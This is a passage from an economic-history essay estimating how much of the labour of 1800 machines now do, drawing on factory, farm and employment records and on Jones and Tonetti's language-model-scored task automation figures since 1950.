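Even this estimate may be too high. Factory owners presumably put power where they expected it to save the most time, which would make power look more effective than it was. To correct for this, a member of the research team who knew the history of technology received only a list of the verbs describing the work, and judged which activities machines could have done anywhere in the world by 1900. These included "cutting" and "sewing" but not "overseeing" or "finishing". Using these judgements to predict which operations had power lowers power's share of the saving to 24%.

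Division of labour accounts for another 16%. The typical factory worker performed just one of the operations, which saved time changing tools and let people do what they were best at. Larger production runs and shorter working days contributed a little, and about a tenth reflects the greater age of the hand records. These figures are correlations, and roughly a third of the saving remains unexplained. Still, the regression implies that even a typical unpowered operation took only about 30% of the time it had taken by hand, and most of that saving came without any machine in Wright's sense.

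The study of de-skilling reaches a similar result about the workers. On average, skilled craftsmen and the few white-collar workers did 44% of the work in hand production and 13% in the factory. Their share fell by 36 percentage points in powered operations, but also by about 24 points in unpowered ones. Less skilled workers came to do a larger share of the work in 36% of all operations. Atack and colleagues attribute only about 16% of this shift to powered machinery and substantially more to the division of labour. The decline of a craft is therefore weak evidence that machines could do the craftsman's work, since a less skilled person often took over a small part of it.

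### Hours per bushel and per bale

Official figures for farming go back further. The U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Labor Used to Produce Field Crops* (1964) estimates the hours of labour used to produce three major crops from about 1800 onward.

| | Wheat, hours per 100 bushels | Corn, hours per 100 bushels | Cotton, hours per bale |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 373 | 344 | 601 |
| About 1840 | 233 | 276 | 438 |
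| About 1880 | 152 | 180 | 303 |
| About 1900 | 108 | 147 | 284 |
| 1925–29 | 74 | 115 | 268 |
| 1945–49 | 34 | 53 | 146 |
| 1960–63 | 12 | 11 | 49 |

Over the whole period, the labour needed per unit of output fell by 97% for wheat and corn and by 92% for cotton, and the decline sped up. An hour of labour produced three and a half times as much wheat in 1900 as in 1800, and nine times as much in the early 1960s as in 1900. *Labor hours per unit of production and related factors, by commodity*, by Acquaye, Alston and Pardey, extends the series to 1986.

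Horses pulled most of the new farm machines of the nineteenth century. In wheat, the most important were the reaper, which cut the crop, and the thresher, which separated the grain from the straw. Parker and Klein (1966) give the hours for each task in *Productivity Growth in Grain Production in the United States, 1840–60 and 1900–10*. In 1839, an acre of wheat took about 14 hours of ploughing, sowing and harrowing and another 14 of harvesting, and each bushel took 44 minutes to thresh. By about 1909, the preparation took five and a half hours, the harvest less than two and a half, and a bushel took 12 minutes to thresh. Farmers still picked corn by hand, so nearly all the saving in that crop came before the harvest, mainly from weeding with horse-drawn cultivators instead of hoes.

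Machines account for only part of the gain, because farming also moved west. Parker and Klein estimate that the machines of 1909 alone would have made wheat output per hour on the farms of 1839 about 2.5 times as high, while the westward shift alone would have added only 9%. All the changes together produced a 4.2-fold gain, since the machines worked especially well on western land. Parker and Klein credit mechanization directly with 60% of the improvement in wheat, 51% in oats and 56% in corn. In areas with a dry harvest season, the weather also helped many farms stop binding wheat into sheaves and standing them up to dry.

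Engines replaced horses on farms in the twentieth century. American farms had about 1,000 tractors in 1910 and 4.7 million in 1963, along with more than a million combines. The hours of labour needed for each crop fell sharply as its own harvesting machine arrived. Combines already harvested 86% of rice by 1950, and over the next decade labour per acre fell by only 2 hours, from 14.5. The share of peanuts harvested by combine rose from 20% to 76% between 1950 and 1959, and labour fell from 36 hours an acre to 22.

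Cotton shows how one task that is hard to mechanise can limit the total labour saved. The hours of labour per bale barely changed between 1900 and the late 1920s. In New Mexico in 1959, picking an acre still took 98 hours by hand, compared with about three by mechanical picker. In Tennessee, where machines picked only 8% of the crop, harvesting still averaged 84 hours an acre. Eliminating all the labour of ploughing and planting there would still have left most of the work.

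Higher yields, rather than machines, account for some of the fall in hours per bushel. Corn yields rose from 25 bushels an acre to 62 because of better varieties, fertilisers and pesticides. At the old yield, the labour per acre of the early 1960s would have come to 28 hours per 100 bushels instead of 11, a saving of 92% since 1800 rather than 97%. Tobacco is a more extreme case, because growers spent more hours on each acre in the early 1960s than around 1912. Labour per pound still fell by more than a third because yields more than doubled.

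The early figures are also rough. For wheat, Parker and Klein estimate 317 hours per 100 bushels in 1839 and 76 around 1909, a much steeper fall than the official one. Much of their early evidence comes from plantation records and farms that entered competitions, and they leave out carting the crop to the barn or to market. The Illinois State Museum's *Mechanization of Farming* gives only about 80 hours for 100 bushels of corn in 1850, far below the official averages before and after that date. Its figure is based on a yield of 40 bushels an acre, which explains part of the gap. The exact level for 1800 is unreliable, but only an enormous error would change the conclusion that machines and better yields together removed most of the labour.

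### Spinning

Cotton spinning was among the first tasks that machines took over in the industrial revolution. Until 1760, English cotton machines were nearly as simple as India's, according to *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning, 1835*, an extract from an early history of the trade. A spinning wheel had one spindle and needed one person. In the 1890s, a mill in Oldham, near Manchester, ran 70,000 spindles with 167 workers, according to Schulze-Gaevernitz's *The Cotton Trade in England*. That is about 420 spindles per worker, counting those who mixed the cotton, carded it and packed the yarn.

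Hours of labour per pound of yarn would be a better measure than spindles per worker, which does not capture increases in the output of each spindle. One type of spindle in use in 1884 turned 4,200 times a minute and spun 24 hanks a week (a hank is 840 yards of cotton yarn). A newer type in 1891 turned 9,000 times a minute and spun 40 to 50 hanks in a shorter working week.

The timing of the savings also matters. Maw (2021), in *After the great inventions*, argues that historians have overstated the gains from the first switch from hand to machine spinning, and that larger gains came later, when the machines became bigger and faster and needed fewer people to run them. A list of tasks would have shown spinning as mechanized once the first machines had spread, and would not have recorded any of the later improvement.

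Mills with the same kind of machine could use very different amounts of labour. Schulze-Gaevernitz compares Oldham with Mulhouse in Alsace. Mills in both towns spun on self-actors, mules that ran through the spinning cycle under their own power, but Mulhouse employed 5.8 workers per 1,000 spindles, more than twice Oldham's 2.4.

### The labour that nobody timed

All these records concern goods that people made both before and after mechanization, which suits a comparison of hours but leaves out a large part of working life. Wright's study has nothing on services except nine entries for transport. Nobody timed the work of schoolteachers, nurses or maids, or a family's own cooking and washing. Coverage is uneven even in farming. Wheat, oats and corn took up about 55% of the harvested cropland in 1910, but dairying made up about 16% of farm output early in the century, according to Bateman's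 *Labor Inputs and Productivity in American Dairy Agriculture, 1850–1910*. An average saving for the whole economy of 1800 would need figures for all this work, and would surely be lower than the saving for wheat.

New and better goods cause the opposite problem. The bicycle has no hand-made version for comparison, so the savings don't measure what machines added by making it possible. Of the matched operations, 63% belonged to products that Wright's staff judged better when factory-made, and only 6% to products they judged better when made by hand. Factory-made shoes may therefore have been better as well as quicker to make.

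Some of the labour moved to work that the official crop figures omit. They count only direct work on the crop, not repairing machinery, building tractors or refining fuel. Counting that labour would reduce the saving. But the wheat figures also omit the work of growing feed for plough horses, and including it would increase the saving. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of the tractor in American agriculture, estimates that by 1944 farmers were saving about 1.1 billion hours a year because they had less feed to grow. Together with the time that tractors, cars and trucks saved directly, this came to almost a quarter of the farm labour required that year.

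### Why 85% less time is not 85% of tasks automated

Suppose a product takes 100 tasks of one hour each. One factory hands 85 of the tasks entirely to machines and leaves the other 15 unchanged. Another keeps a worker on every task but uses machines to cut each one to nine minutes. Both factories now need 15 hours of labour per product, so their output per hour of labour is the same. But the first has automated 85% of the tasks, while the second has automated none, at least in the strict sense that a machine does the whole task.

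Wright's factories were much closer to the second. Labour time in the matched operations fell by 83%, and powered machines had some part in 55% of them. But the strictly automated share was zero, because every operation on the agents' list had at least one worker. Dividing the operations more finely would raise that share, because machines often took over the movement of a knife or needle.

The two measures can also differ in the other direction. If the 85 automated tasks were short and together took 40 of the 100 hours, machines have automated 85% of the tasks but saved only 40% of the time. Weighting each task by its hours fixes this problem but not the earlier one, because a task that someone still performs in nine minutes counts as unautomated whatever its weight.

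To double its output, the second factory must double the workers on all 100 tasks, just as the harvest needs a driver for every extra machine. The first factory needs more workers on only 15 tasks, and if machines take over those too, it can grow without hiring anyone.

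## Employment records: how much of the work of 1800 is now mechanized

Hours per bushel and per shoe show how machines changed the labor needed to make particular goods. To judge the work of 1800 as a whole, we also need to know how many people grew wheat, made shoes or taught school. Popular versions of the claim that most of this work is now mechanized rarely include those counts. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, writes that machines "took over most tasks long ago" and that we fail to notice because each generation takes its own world as normal. Weber's figures mostly show the decline in farm employment. They are decent evidence for America and weaker evidence for Britain, but in both cases we need an assumption about output before we can use them to measure automation.

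### Farming, manufacturing and services since 1800

Economists have to reconstruct the American workforce of 1800 from population counts and from the flawed occupational censuses of 1820 and 1840. Lebergott (1966), in *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960*, estimated that 1.4 million of 1.9 million workers, or 74%, worked on farms. Lebergott later accepted a smaller total workforce of about 1.7 million, which raises the share to 83%. Weiss (1992), in *U.S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860*, estimated 1.27 million farm workers out of 1.71 million, also 74%.

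Part of the gap comes from different estimates of how many rural slaves farmed. Lebergott assumed about nine in ten, while Weiss used county records to estimate three in four. For 1850 and 1860, Weiss also counted as farm workers several hundred thousand "laborers" whose census entries named no industry. Weiss's series therefore starts lower than Lebergott's revised one, ends higher and falls more slowly. Weiss checks it against the rural share of the population, which fell by 0.2% a year between 1820 and 1840. The farm share fell by 0.3% a year in Weiss's series and by 1.1% in Lebergott's. It could not have fallen so much faster than the rural share unless a great many farmers took up other rural work, so Weiss's figures look better.

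The British figures are given to a decimal place but rest on rough assumptions. Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2011), in *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain*, start from a table of families that Patrick Colquhoun published in 1806. The table groups 600,000 families as "labourers, cottagers and paupers" without naming an industry. Broadberry and colleagues assign 64% of them to farming, a ratio they take from military surveys of three districts in 1522. Assigning all of them to farming, as earlier work had done, would raise the share of men in farming from 34.5% to 45%. Broadberry and colleagues also assume that women worked 30% of all the days worked.

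Shaw-Taylor (2024), in *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*, uses better data. From 1813, Anglican baptism registers had to record the father's occupation, and the data include nearly all of the 11,400 registers. Based on these records, an estimated 42% of men in England and Wales worked in farming. Combining this figure with Broadberry and colleagues' treatment of women would put farming's share of the whole workforce at about 36%, compared with their own estimate of 31%.

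| | US farming | US manufacturing | British farming | British industry | British services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–01 | 74% or 83% | – | 31% | 37% | 32% |
| 1840 | 67% or 63% | 9% | – | – | – |
| 1850–51 | 60% or 55% | 15% | 24% | 46% | 31% |
| 1870–71 | 53% | 19% | 17% | 47% | 36% |
| 1900 | 40% | 20% | – | – | – |
| 1920 | 26% | 27% | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 17% | 20% | – | – | – |
| 1960 | 8% | 23% | – | – | – |
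| 2025 | 1.5% | 7% | 0.9% | – | – |

Where the US column has two figures, Weiss's comes first and Lebergott's second. The British figures from 1851 onward cover England and Wales, except the last, which covers the United Kingdom. The 2025 farm shares are modelled estimates by the International Labour Organization (ILO), published by the World Bank and reproduced in HistorySaid's *Agriculture Employment 2025*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a lower US figure of 0.9%, but it counts only wage and salary jobs and lists the self-employed, who presumably include many farmers, separately. Our World in Data relays the series producers' warning that counting only employees can severely understate farm employment.

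Manufacturing employment rose for a century and then fell, and services took in most of the workers no longer needed on farms and in factories. Trade alone employed 6% of American workers in 1840 and 19% in 1960. By the Bureau's count, services, including government, made up about 81% of US jobs in 2025.

The claim that most people worked on the land in 1800 is therefore true of the United States but not of Britain, where industry already employed more people than farming. Industry could employ this many people without widespread factories because the sector covers anyone who makes a physical product, including village blacksmiths and weavers working at home (Shaw-Taylor, 2025, *When did England and Wales industrialise?*).

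### Why a falling share does not measure automation

A sector's share of the workforce is the labour it needs per unit of output multiplied by its output per worker in the whole economy. Between two dates, then,

s₁ / s₀ = (a₁ / a₀) × (q₁ / q₀),

where s is the sector's share of workers, a is the labour needed per unit and q is the sector's output divided by the number of workers in the economy. Machines lower a. Whether the share falls depends on what happens to q, and that varies enormously from one product to another.

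People can eat only so much, so as labour per bushel fell, farming's share of workers fell too. Demand for cloth had no such limit in the nineteenth century. Bessen (2016) reports in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* that machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during that century, but the number of weavers rose. Since each yard needed only a fiftieth of the labour, weavers must have been producing more than fifty times as much cloth.

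In United States cotton textiles as a whole, labour productivity rose nearly thirtyfold over the century and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour at the end as at the start (Bessen 2019, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*). Lebergott counted 72,000 wage earners in cotton mills in 1840 and 450,000 in 1920.

Bessen's explanation is a small model of demand. Output is A·L, where L is labour and A is output per worker. If competition keeps the price in line with labour cost, the price falls in proportion as A rises. With wages and incomes held constant, the change in employment is then

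d ln L / d ln A = ε − 1,

where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Above 1, better machines mean more jobs in the industry, and below 1 they mean fewer. Bessen argues that ε starts high and declines. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal to its owner, but when cloth is dear many people can't afford even the more valuable uses, and every fall in price brings in new buyers. Later, people also have their curtains, and cheaper cloth sells only a little more.

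The number of production workers making broadwoven fabric in the United States later fell, from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Imports took some of those jobs, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. Output per hour rose both while employment was growing and while it was falling, so the number of weavers is a poor measure of mechanization. In 1900, it would have suggested that weaving was becoming less mechanized.

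Labour productivity grew by about 3% a year in cotton textiles from 1820 to 1900, and by 2.3% to 2.6% a year in grain from the middle of the century to its end. If rapid mechanization were enough to reduce employment in an industry, the mills should have lost workers before the farms did.

*More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) attributes almost all of the growth in weavers' productivity to labour-saving technical change, but finds that much of the saving behind the 98% came from the knowledge and skills that weavers acquired, rather than from inventions. The rise in the number of weavers also hides much hardship. In Britain, cheap machine-spun yarn first increased the demand for handloom weavers, and then the power loom destroyed their livelihoods (MIT Stone Center, 2026). Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

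Farming's share of employment can also fall with little mechanization. Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2012), in *When did Britain industrialise?*, find that it fell in England from about 60% in 1381 to 38% in 1700, long before the mechanical reaper. Conversely, mechanization can proceed while the number of farm workers rises. American farms had 1.3 million workers in 1800 and 11.8 million in 1910, though the labour needed to produce a bushel of wheat had fallen by about 70%.

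Between 1860 and 1880 US farm employment rose by half, from 5.9 million to 8.9 million, and many of the added workers were feeding other countries. British farm employment fell by about 15% over the same years as American wheat reached European markets, so some of the work that disappeared from British farms had moved to American ones. The economic historian Gregory Clark has proposed raising Britain's historical farm share to allow for imported food. Broadberry and colleagues object that he makes no such allowance for the modern countries in the comparison. That is a fair objection to his use of farm shares to infer incomes, but a measure of automation plainly needs some correction of this kind, because imported food also took labour to produce.

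Statisticians also classify the same work differently when someone other than a farmer does it. Lebergott notes that before the Civil War farmers did much of the country's crude new building themselves, with the help of labourers or slaves, so little of it appears as construction employment. When later farmers hired carpenters, the farm share of work fell although no machine was involved. For Britain, Broadberry and colleagues cite research suggesting that farmers' work in other occupations was roughly offset by other workers' farm work, but nobody has shown the same for American farms.

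### An estimate for the work of 1800

The equation for shares can be turned round to give the labour saved in the whole of farming, including the milk, fruit and vegetables that the crop records leave out. The US farm share fell from 74.4% to 1.5%. If farm output per worker in the economy had stayed the same, the labour needed per unit would have fallen to

1.52 / 74.4 ≈ 0.020

of its old level, a saving of 98%. The assumption about output matters surprisingly little: if output per worker had halved the saving would be 96%, and if it had doubled, 99%.

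That figure includes every cause, not only machines. If the 60% that Parker and Klein credited to mechanization in nineteenth-century wheat held for all of farming over two centuries, measured in logarithms, machines alone would have cut the labour to

0.0204^0.6 ≈ 0.097,

a saving of 90%. Extending a result for one crop this far is obviously a stretch, so the low case in the table assumes 75%, which is what machines would have saved if they accounted for only a little over a third of the improvement.

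| Work in the United States in 1800 | Share of workers | Labour saved, low | Labour saved, central | Labour saved, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 74% | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| Making goods by hand | 10% | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| Building, transport, trade and other labour | 12% | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| Domestic service, teaching, preaching, medicine and government | 4% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| **All counted work** | 100% | **66%** | **84%** | **95%** |

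The totals are weighted averages, as in the invented three-sector example, where the result happened to be similar, at 86%.

Only the first row rests on solid employment estimates. The 10% for making goods is a guess, but it is in line with later figures. Lebergott puts 9% of workers in manufacturing in 1840, and Bessen cites a share below 12% for 1820. The starting point for mechanization is clear, because Atack and colleagues describe American manufacturing in 1800 as almost entirely the work of artisans with simple tools. The central estimate of 90% raises the 83% saving of the 1890s to account for another century of new machines. The low estimate of 70% allows for the part of the saving that came from dividing up the work.

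No production records support the third row. Cranes, lorries and cash registers must have saved a lot of labour, but no one knows how much they saved compared with the builders, carters and shopkeepers of 1800. For the fourth row, Lebergott counts 40,000 domestic servants and 5,000 teachers, who made up 2.6% of Weiss's labour force. The rest of the row is an allowance for clergy, doctors and officials.

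Farming accounts for most of the gap between the low and high totals, 17 of 28 points, while the guesswork in the third row accounts for fewer than 7. The share of Americans who farmed in 1800 has long been disputed, but the choice of estimate hardly changes the central total. Replacing 74% with Lebergott's revised 83%, and shrinking the other rows in proportion, raises it from 84% to 86%.

### Work that the estimate leaves out or may get wrong

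The most serious omission is unpaid work. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization points out that official statistics define employment by a person's main job and include only activities done for pay or profit. Historical labour-force estimates have much the same gap. They may leave out a woman who cooked, washed, sewed and raised children on a farm in 1800, and if they include her, they count her as a farm worker.

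Nobody surveyed how Americans spent their time in 1800, so the hours spent on housework are unknown. If housework took as many hours as all the counted work, the central estimate of 84% implies that machines have removed more than half of the combined labour if they have saved more than 16% of the housework. With the low estimate of 66%, they need to have saved more than 34%. Piped water, washing machines and ready-made cloth have surely cut the labour of making and washing a shirt by more than that, but minding a small child takes about as long as it ever did. The overall saving in housework therefore seems to exceed 16%, but it may not exceed 34% if childcare took up most of the day.

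In domestic service, it is hard to distinguish work that machines eliminated from work that passed to someone else. Servants made up 2% of American workers in 1800, nearly 8% in 1870 and 3% in 1960. Weber asks where the laundresses and fire stokers went. Thermostats and washing machines removed some of their work, but a family that let its laundress go had to load the machine, hang out the clothes and iron them itself. Bessen makes the same distinction about airport check-in kiosks, which passed work from airline staff to travellers without necessarily reducing it. The fall in servants since 1870 therefore doesn't support a high figure in the fourth row.

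The number of teachers, by contrast, grew from 5,000 in 1800 to 1.85 million in 1960, and pupils went from attending school for a few months a year to attending for most of it. Machines may have done almost nothing to reduce the labour of teaching a child to read, preaching a sermon or hearing a lawsuit. This barely affects the estimate because so few people did these jobs in 1800. Setting the whole fourth row to zero lowers the central total by less than a point. The same jobs would make up a much larger share of a count based on current employment. In 2025, private health care and social assistance provided 13.7% of US jobs, and state and local government, which runs the public schools, provided another 12.1%.

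The saving of 98% already includes crops that people in the United States still pick by hand, such as strawberries, because those pickers are among the 1.5% of workers who remain in farming. It leaves out fruit and vegetables that people pick abroad for American consumers. If a tenth of the farm labour of 1800 had gone into crops that were never mechanized, the central total would drop to about 77%.

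Britain is a harder test, because only 31% of its workers farmed in 1801 and 32% worked in services. Assuming machines saved no labour in services, savings of 90% in farming and industry would have removed 61% of all labour. The low savings of 75% in farming and 70% in industry would have removed 49%. Imported food weakens the case further, since Britain's small farm workforce no longer does all the farming it depends on. Machines have still probably taken over most of the British work of 1801, but the margin is thinner than in America and depends on trades in which nobody has measured the labour saved.

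The available numbers can't show that machines do most of the world's farm work of 1800, and in much of Africa machines very probably don't. FAO's *Employment indicators 2000–2023 (July 2025 update)* (2025) puts 916 million people in farming, forestry and fishing in 2023, or 26.1% of all employment. The share is 5% in Europe and 46% in Africa. If the world's farm share in 1800 was the same as America's, and farm output per worker across all industries has not changed, the labour needed per unit of output would have fallen by 65%. By the 60% rule, machines alone would have saved only 47%. The rule comes from American wheat and may overstate the effect of machines in places where farmers gained more from fertiliser and new seed than from tractors. Allowing for better diets would raise the 47%.

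Producing what the counted workforce of the United States produced in 1800 would now take between a twentieth and a third of the labour it took then, most likely about a sixth, mainly because of machines. This estimate does not cover uncounted workers or other kinds of country. It also measures automation only in the loose sense. The strictly automated share is certainly smaller, but it cannot be measured from employment records, because a combine driver and a man with a scythe each appear in them as one farm worker.

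## Estimates of the automated share since 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Their estimate relies on a language model's judgments about lists of tasks, because employment records can't show what share of tasks machines do.

The work is still in progress. Jones and Tonetti issued the latest version as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in November 2026. Unless another date is given, the figures below come from the March 2026 draft, which has a notice on its title page that the numbers may change.

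### Tasks scored by a language model

Jones and Tonetti estimated the automated share using Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes a report on them. They had first considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but that would have been a major undertaking, and keeping the assistants' judgements consistent would have been hard. The model listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector. For motor vehicles, their instructions gave examples such as assembling engines, installing windshields and managing the factory. The model then estimated how automated each task was at ten-year intervals. A task could score 10% or 85%, for example, if machines did only part of it or if only some firms had the machines. The automated share is the unweighted average of these scores.

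A plain average gives installing windshields as much weight as managing the factory. Jones and Tonetti use one because their model already includes a task's importance in the figures for how productive people and machines are at it. But equal weighting makes their percentages hard to compare with Davidson's, which weight tasks by value.

The instructions use the strict sense of automation, defining automated tasks as those "performed without human involvement". But it is hard to believe that a third of the tasks in American business met that definition in 1950, when tractors had drivers and machine tools had operators. The language model probably counted some use of human-operated machines as automation, which would put its percentages somewhere between those for the strict sense and the loose one.

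The estimates are rough in other ways too. The instructions told the model not to neglect tasks that machines now do completely, such as painting cars. That reminder may have kept the list from omitting such tasks, but it may also have led the model to include too many of them. The instructions for motor vehicles also ask what fraction of "farms" had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the version for agriculture. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times, which would at least show how much the answers vary.

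### Why the list has no new tasks

The list uses a fixed 1950 baseline but includes only tasks that are still part of production today. It leaves out tasks that have appeared since 1950, such as entering data into a spreadsheet, and tasks that have all but disappeared since then, such as harnessing farm horses. People presumably do most new tasks, at least at first, so counting them would lower the 81%.

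Jones and Tonetti leave new tasks out of their model because every task in it is essential. A new task could therefore limit production, and inventing it could easily make the economy poorer. They instead treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks, so a GPS-guided tractor is another way to till the soil. They also tried a version of the model in which new goods bring new tasks, but it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

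The approach works as long as the tasks are broad. An MRI scanner, for example, can count as a new procedure for the task of diagnosing a patient. But that task is so broad that no machine does all of it, and any score for it is a guess at a percentage. Narrower tasks would be easier to score, but fewer of them would have existed both in 1950 and today.

### A steady rate on a shrinking remainder

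The first row below gives the estimates for private business. The other rows follow from it.

| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that machines do | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Tasks that people still do | 67% | 45% | 28% | 19% |
| Share of people's tasks lost since the previous date | – | 33% | 38% | 32% |
| Automation rate, per year | – | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The automated share rose by 22 points in the first 25 years and by only 9 in the last 23, which looks like a marked slowdown. But machines can only take over what people still do, and in each period they took over about a third of it. The automation rate allows for this by dividing the newly automated tasks by the tasks that remain:

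x = (dβ/dt) / (1 − β),

where β is the automated share. The average for private business is about 1.7% a year.

Agriculture started with a higher automated share than business as a whole, though still below half, and automated at an average rate of 2.0% a year from 1950 to 2021. Computer and electronics manufacturing automated much faster, at 4.2% a year from 1987 to 2017. Machines now do more than 85% of that industry's tasks, compared with about half in retail trade.

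The farm rate of 2% a year seems low compared with the production records. At that rate, machines would have taken over only about a quarter of people's farm tasks between the late 1940s and the early 1960s, while the labour needed to grow a bushel of wheat fell by about two-thirds. But bigger machines and better yields also saved labour on tasks that still needed a person.

### How long ordinary automation takes to reach 50%

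If the automation rate stays constant, the time it takes machines to take over a fraction m of the tasks people do today is

t = −ln(1 − m) / x.

| Share of today's human tasks | Years at 1.7% (private business) | Years at 2.0% (agriculture) | Years at 4.2% (computers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 11 | 5 |
| 50% | 41 | 35 | 17 |
| 90% | 135 | 115 | 55 |
| 99% | 271 | 230 | 110 |

At this rate, machines take over half of the tasks that people do in any given year within about 35 to 41 years. A forecast that machines will do half of the human tasks of 2026 by the mid-2060s therefore only extends the existing trend.

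On these estimates, machines had already taken over half of the tasks that people were doing in 1950 by about 1990, without an explosion in growth. By 2023 the share had reached 72%.

The speed of automation is more informative than the percentage automated. At the trend rate for private business, going from 20% to 50% takes about 28 years, while in Davidson's simulations AI goes from 20% to 100% in a median of about three years. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year never reaches 100%, so anyone who forecasts full automation by some date is forecasting that the rate will rise.

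These waiting times apply to an unweighted count of the tasks machines actually do. A milestone that weights tasks by value, or counts all the tasks machines could do, might arrive earlier or later. The trend also comes from years when AI had little chance to affect it. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a later draft, raises this objection, noting that the data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general-purpose labour by around 2030, which would break the trend. The waiting times in the table assume no such break.

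### Why switching to a machine adds nothing at first

Jones and Tonetti use the automation rate to work out how much of past growth came from automation. They measure growth by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth not explained by increases in capital and labour. TFP in American private business grew by an average of 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023.

Their first answer is that a firm saves nothing at the moment it automates a task. If costs change smoothly, the firm switches just when the machine and the worker cost the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clerk checks an invoice for $1 and a machine can do it for $1.50, but the machine's cost falls by 4% a year. After about ten years the machine also costs $1, so the firm switches with no immediate saving.

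The gain comes after the switch, because automation moves the task to something that improves faster. Ten years later, the machine checks an invoice for 66 cents, while a clerk, who has hardly become any faster, would still do it for about $1. If a machine were already far cheaper than workers when it first came on the market, the switch itself would also raise productivity, but Jones and Tonetti assume in their accounting that this doesn't happen.

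They split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = b + s × m.

Here b is the growth that would occur if machines improved only as fast as people. It includes people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as better product quality. The machines' advantage, m, is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The share of income that goes to capital, s, is about 35% on average.

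Nobody observes b or m directly, so Jones and Tonetti start from a measure of labour productivity that grew by 2.3% a year. Some of that growth didn't require anyone to work better. As machines took over tasks, the same workers could concentrate on the tasks that were left. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti assume a σ of 0.3, which gives

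b ≤ 2.3 − 1.7 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ −0.1.

So people's own improvement and all the other sources together added nothing. The machines' advantage then has to explain all of TFP growth:

m ≥ (1.2 + 0.1) / 0.35 ≈ 3.7.

With unrounded figures, Jones and Tonetti get 3.6 points a year. The near-zero figure for people is less surprising given that the official statistics already exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a college graduate of today would be than one from 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices, if neither had a computer. Today's graduate would probably not be much better.

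Both results are bounds that rest on the assumption that the tasks that pass to machines take up, on average, at least as much labour as those that stay with people. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, and vice versa. The assumption is sensible, but it has exceptions. Picking cotton took far more labour than any other task in growing it, yet it was one of the last to be mechanised. If such cases were typical, the machines' advantage could be smaller than 3.6 points.

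### Freezing the machines' tasks in 1950

An accounting that attributes no gains to automation, either when a task switches to machines or afterwards, can hardly show what automation was worth. Jones and Tonetti therefore imagine an economy in which machines took over no more tasks after 1950. Machines keep improving at their historical pace, but only at the third of tasks they already did, while people keep doing the other two-thirds.

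In that economy, private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. The third of the work done by machines would have become extremely cheap, but since every task is essential, the other two-thirds, which improved slowly, would have held back output. Agriculture would have lost 28% of its TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti freeze automation in 1987 for the other sectors.

| Sector | Automation rate, per year | TFP growth, per year | Growth lost, points per year | Growth lost, share |
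|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frozen in 1950* | | | | |
| Private business | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.0 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.9 | 28% |
| *Frozen in 1987* | | | | |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 1.7% | 1.0 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.8 | 50% |
| Software | 3.2% | 1.8% | 0.9 | 50% |
| Computers | 4.2% | 12.8% | 2.5 | 20% |

In percentage points, the losses on farms and elsewhere are almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.9 a year, although the gap between 87% and 28% makes automation look far less important on farms. The percentages differ because farm productivity grew much faster overall, and up to 1.5 points of its growth came from sources other than the machines' advantage. Better seed may be one of them, as it was for corn yields. Jones and Tonetti add that the machines' advantage was smaller in farming, and that capital already earned a larger share of farm income.

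The 87% also depends on the starting year. Jones and Tonetti compare it to asking how much growth comes from new companies. The answer is nearly all of it if every company founded since 1900 counts as new, but very little if a company is new only in its first year. Similarly, the earlier the year in which automation is frozen, the more of the machines' later improvement counts as a benefit of automation. This is why Jones and Tonetti can give both "zero" and "87%" as answers to the same question. At a Princeton talk in February 2026, they put the figure at "around half".

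None of these is an estimate of what would really have happened if firms had been unable to use machines for anything new. Engineers would have worked on different things, and machines wouldn't have improved at the same pace. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge this and treat the experiment as a way to account for past growth.

### How far the results depend on σ and the automation rate

The 87% estimate has already changed a good deal, and each revision of σ has reduced the estimated contribution of automation. In January, Jones and Tonetti assumed a σ of 0.5, and the loss from freezing automation was 134% of TFP growth. (It can exceed 100% because the other sources of growth came out negative.) In March they chose 0.3, and by July, according to Bayesian Investor, they were using 0.2. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour give values from about 0.3 to 0.7, which are upper limits for σ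 in the model, so the lower choices are reasonable.

The March draft gives these results for private business:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from people and other sources, at most | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
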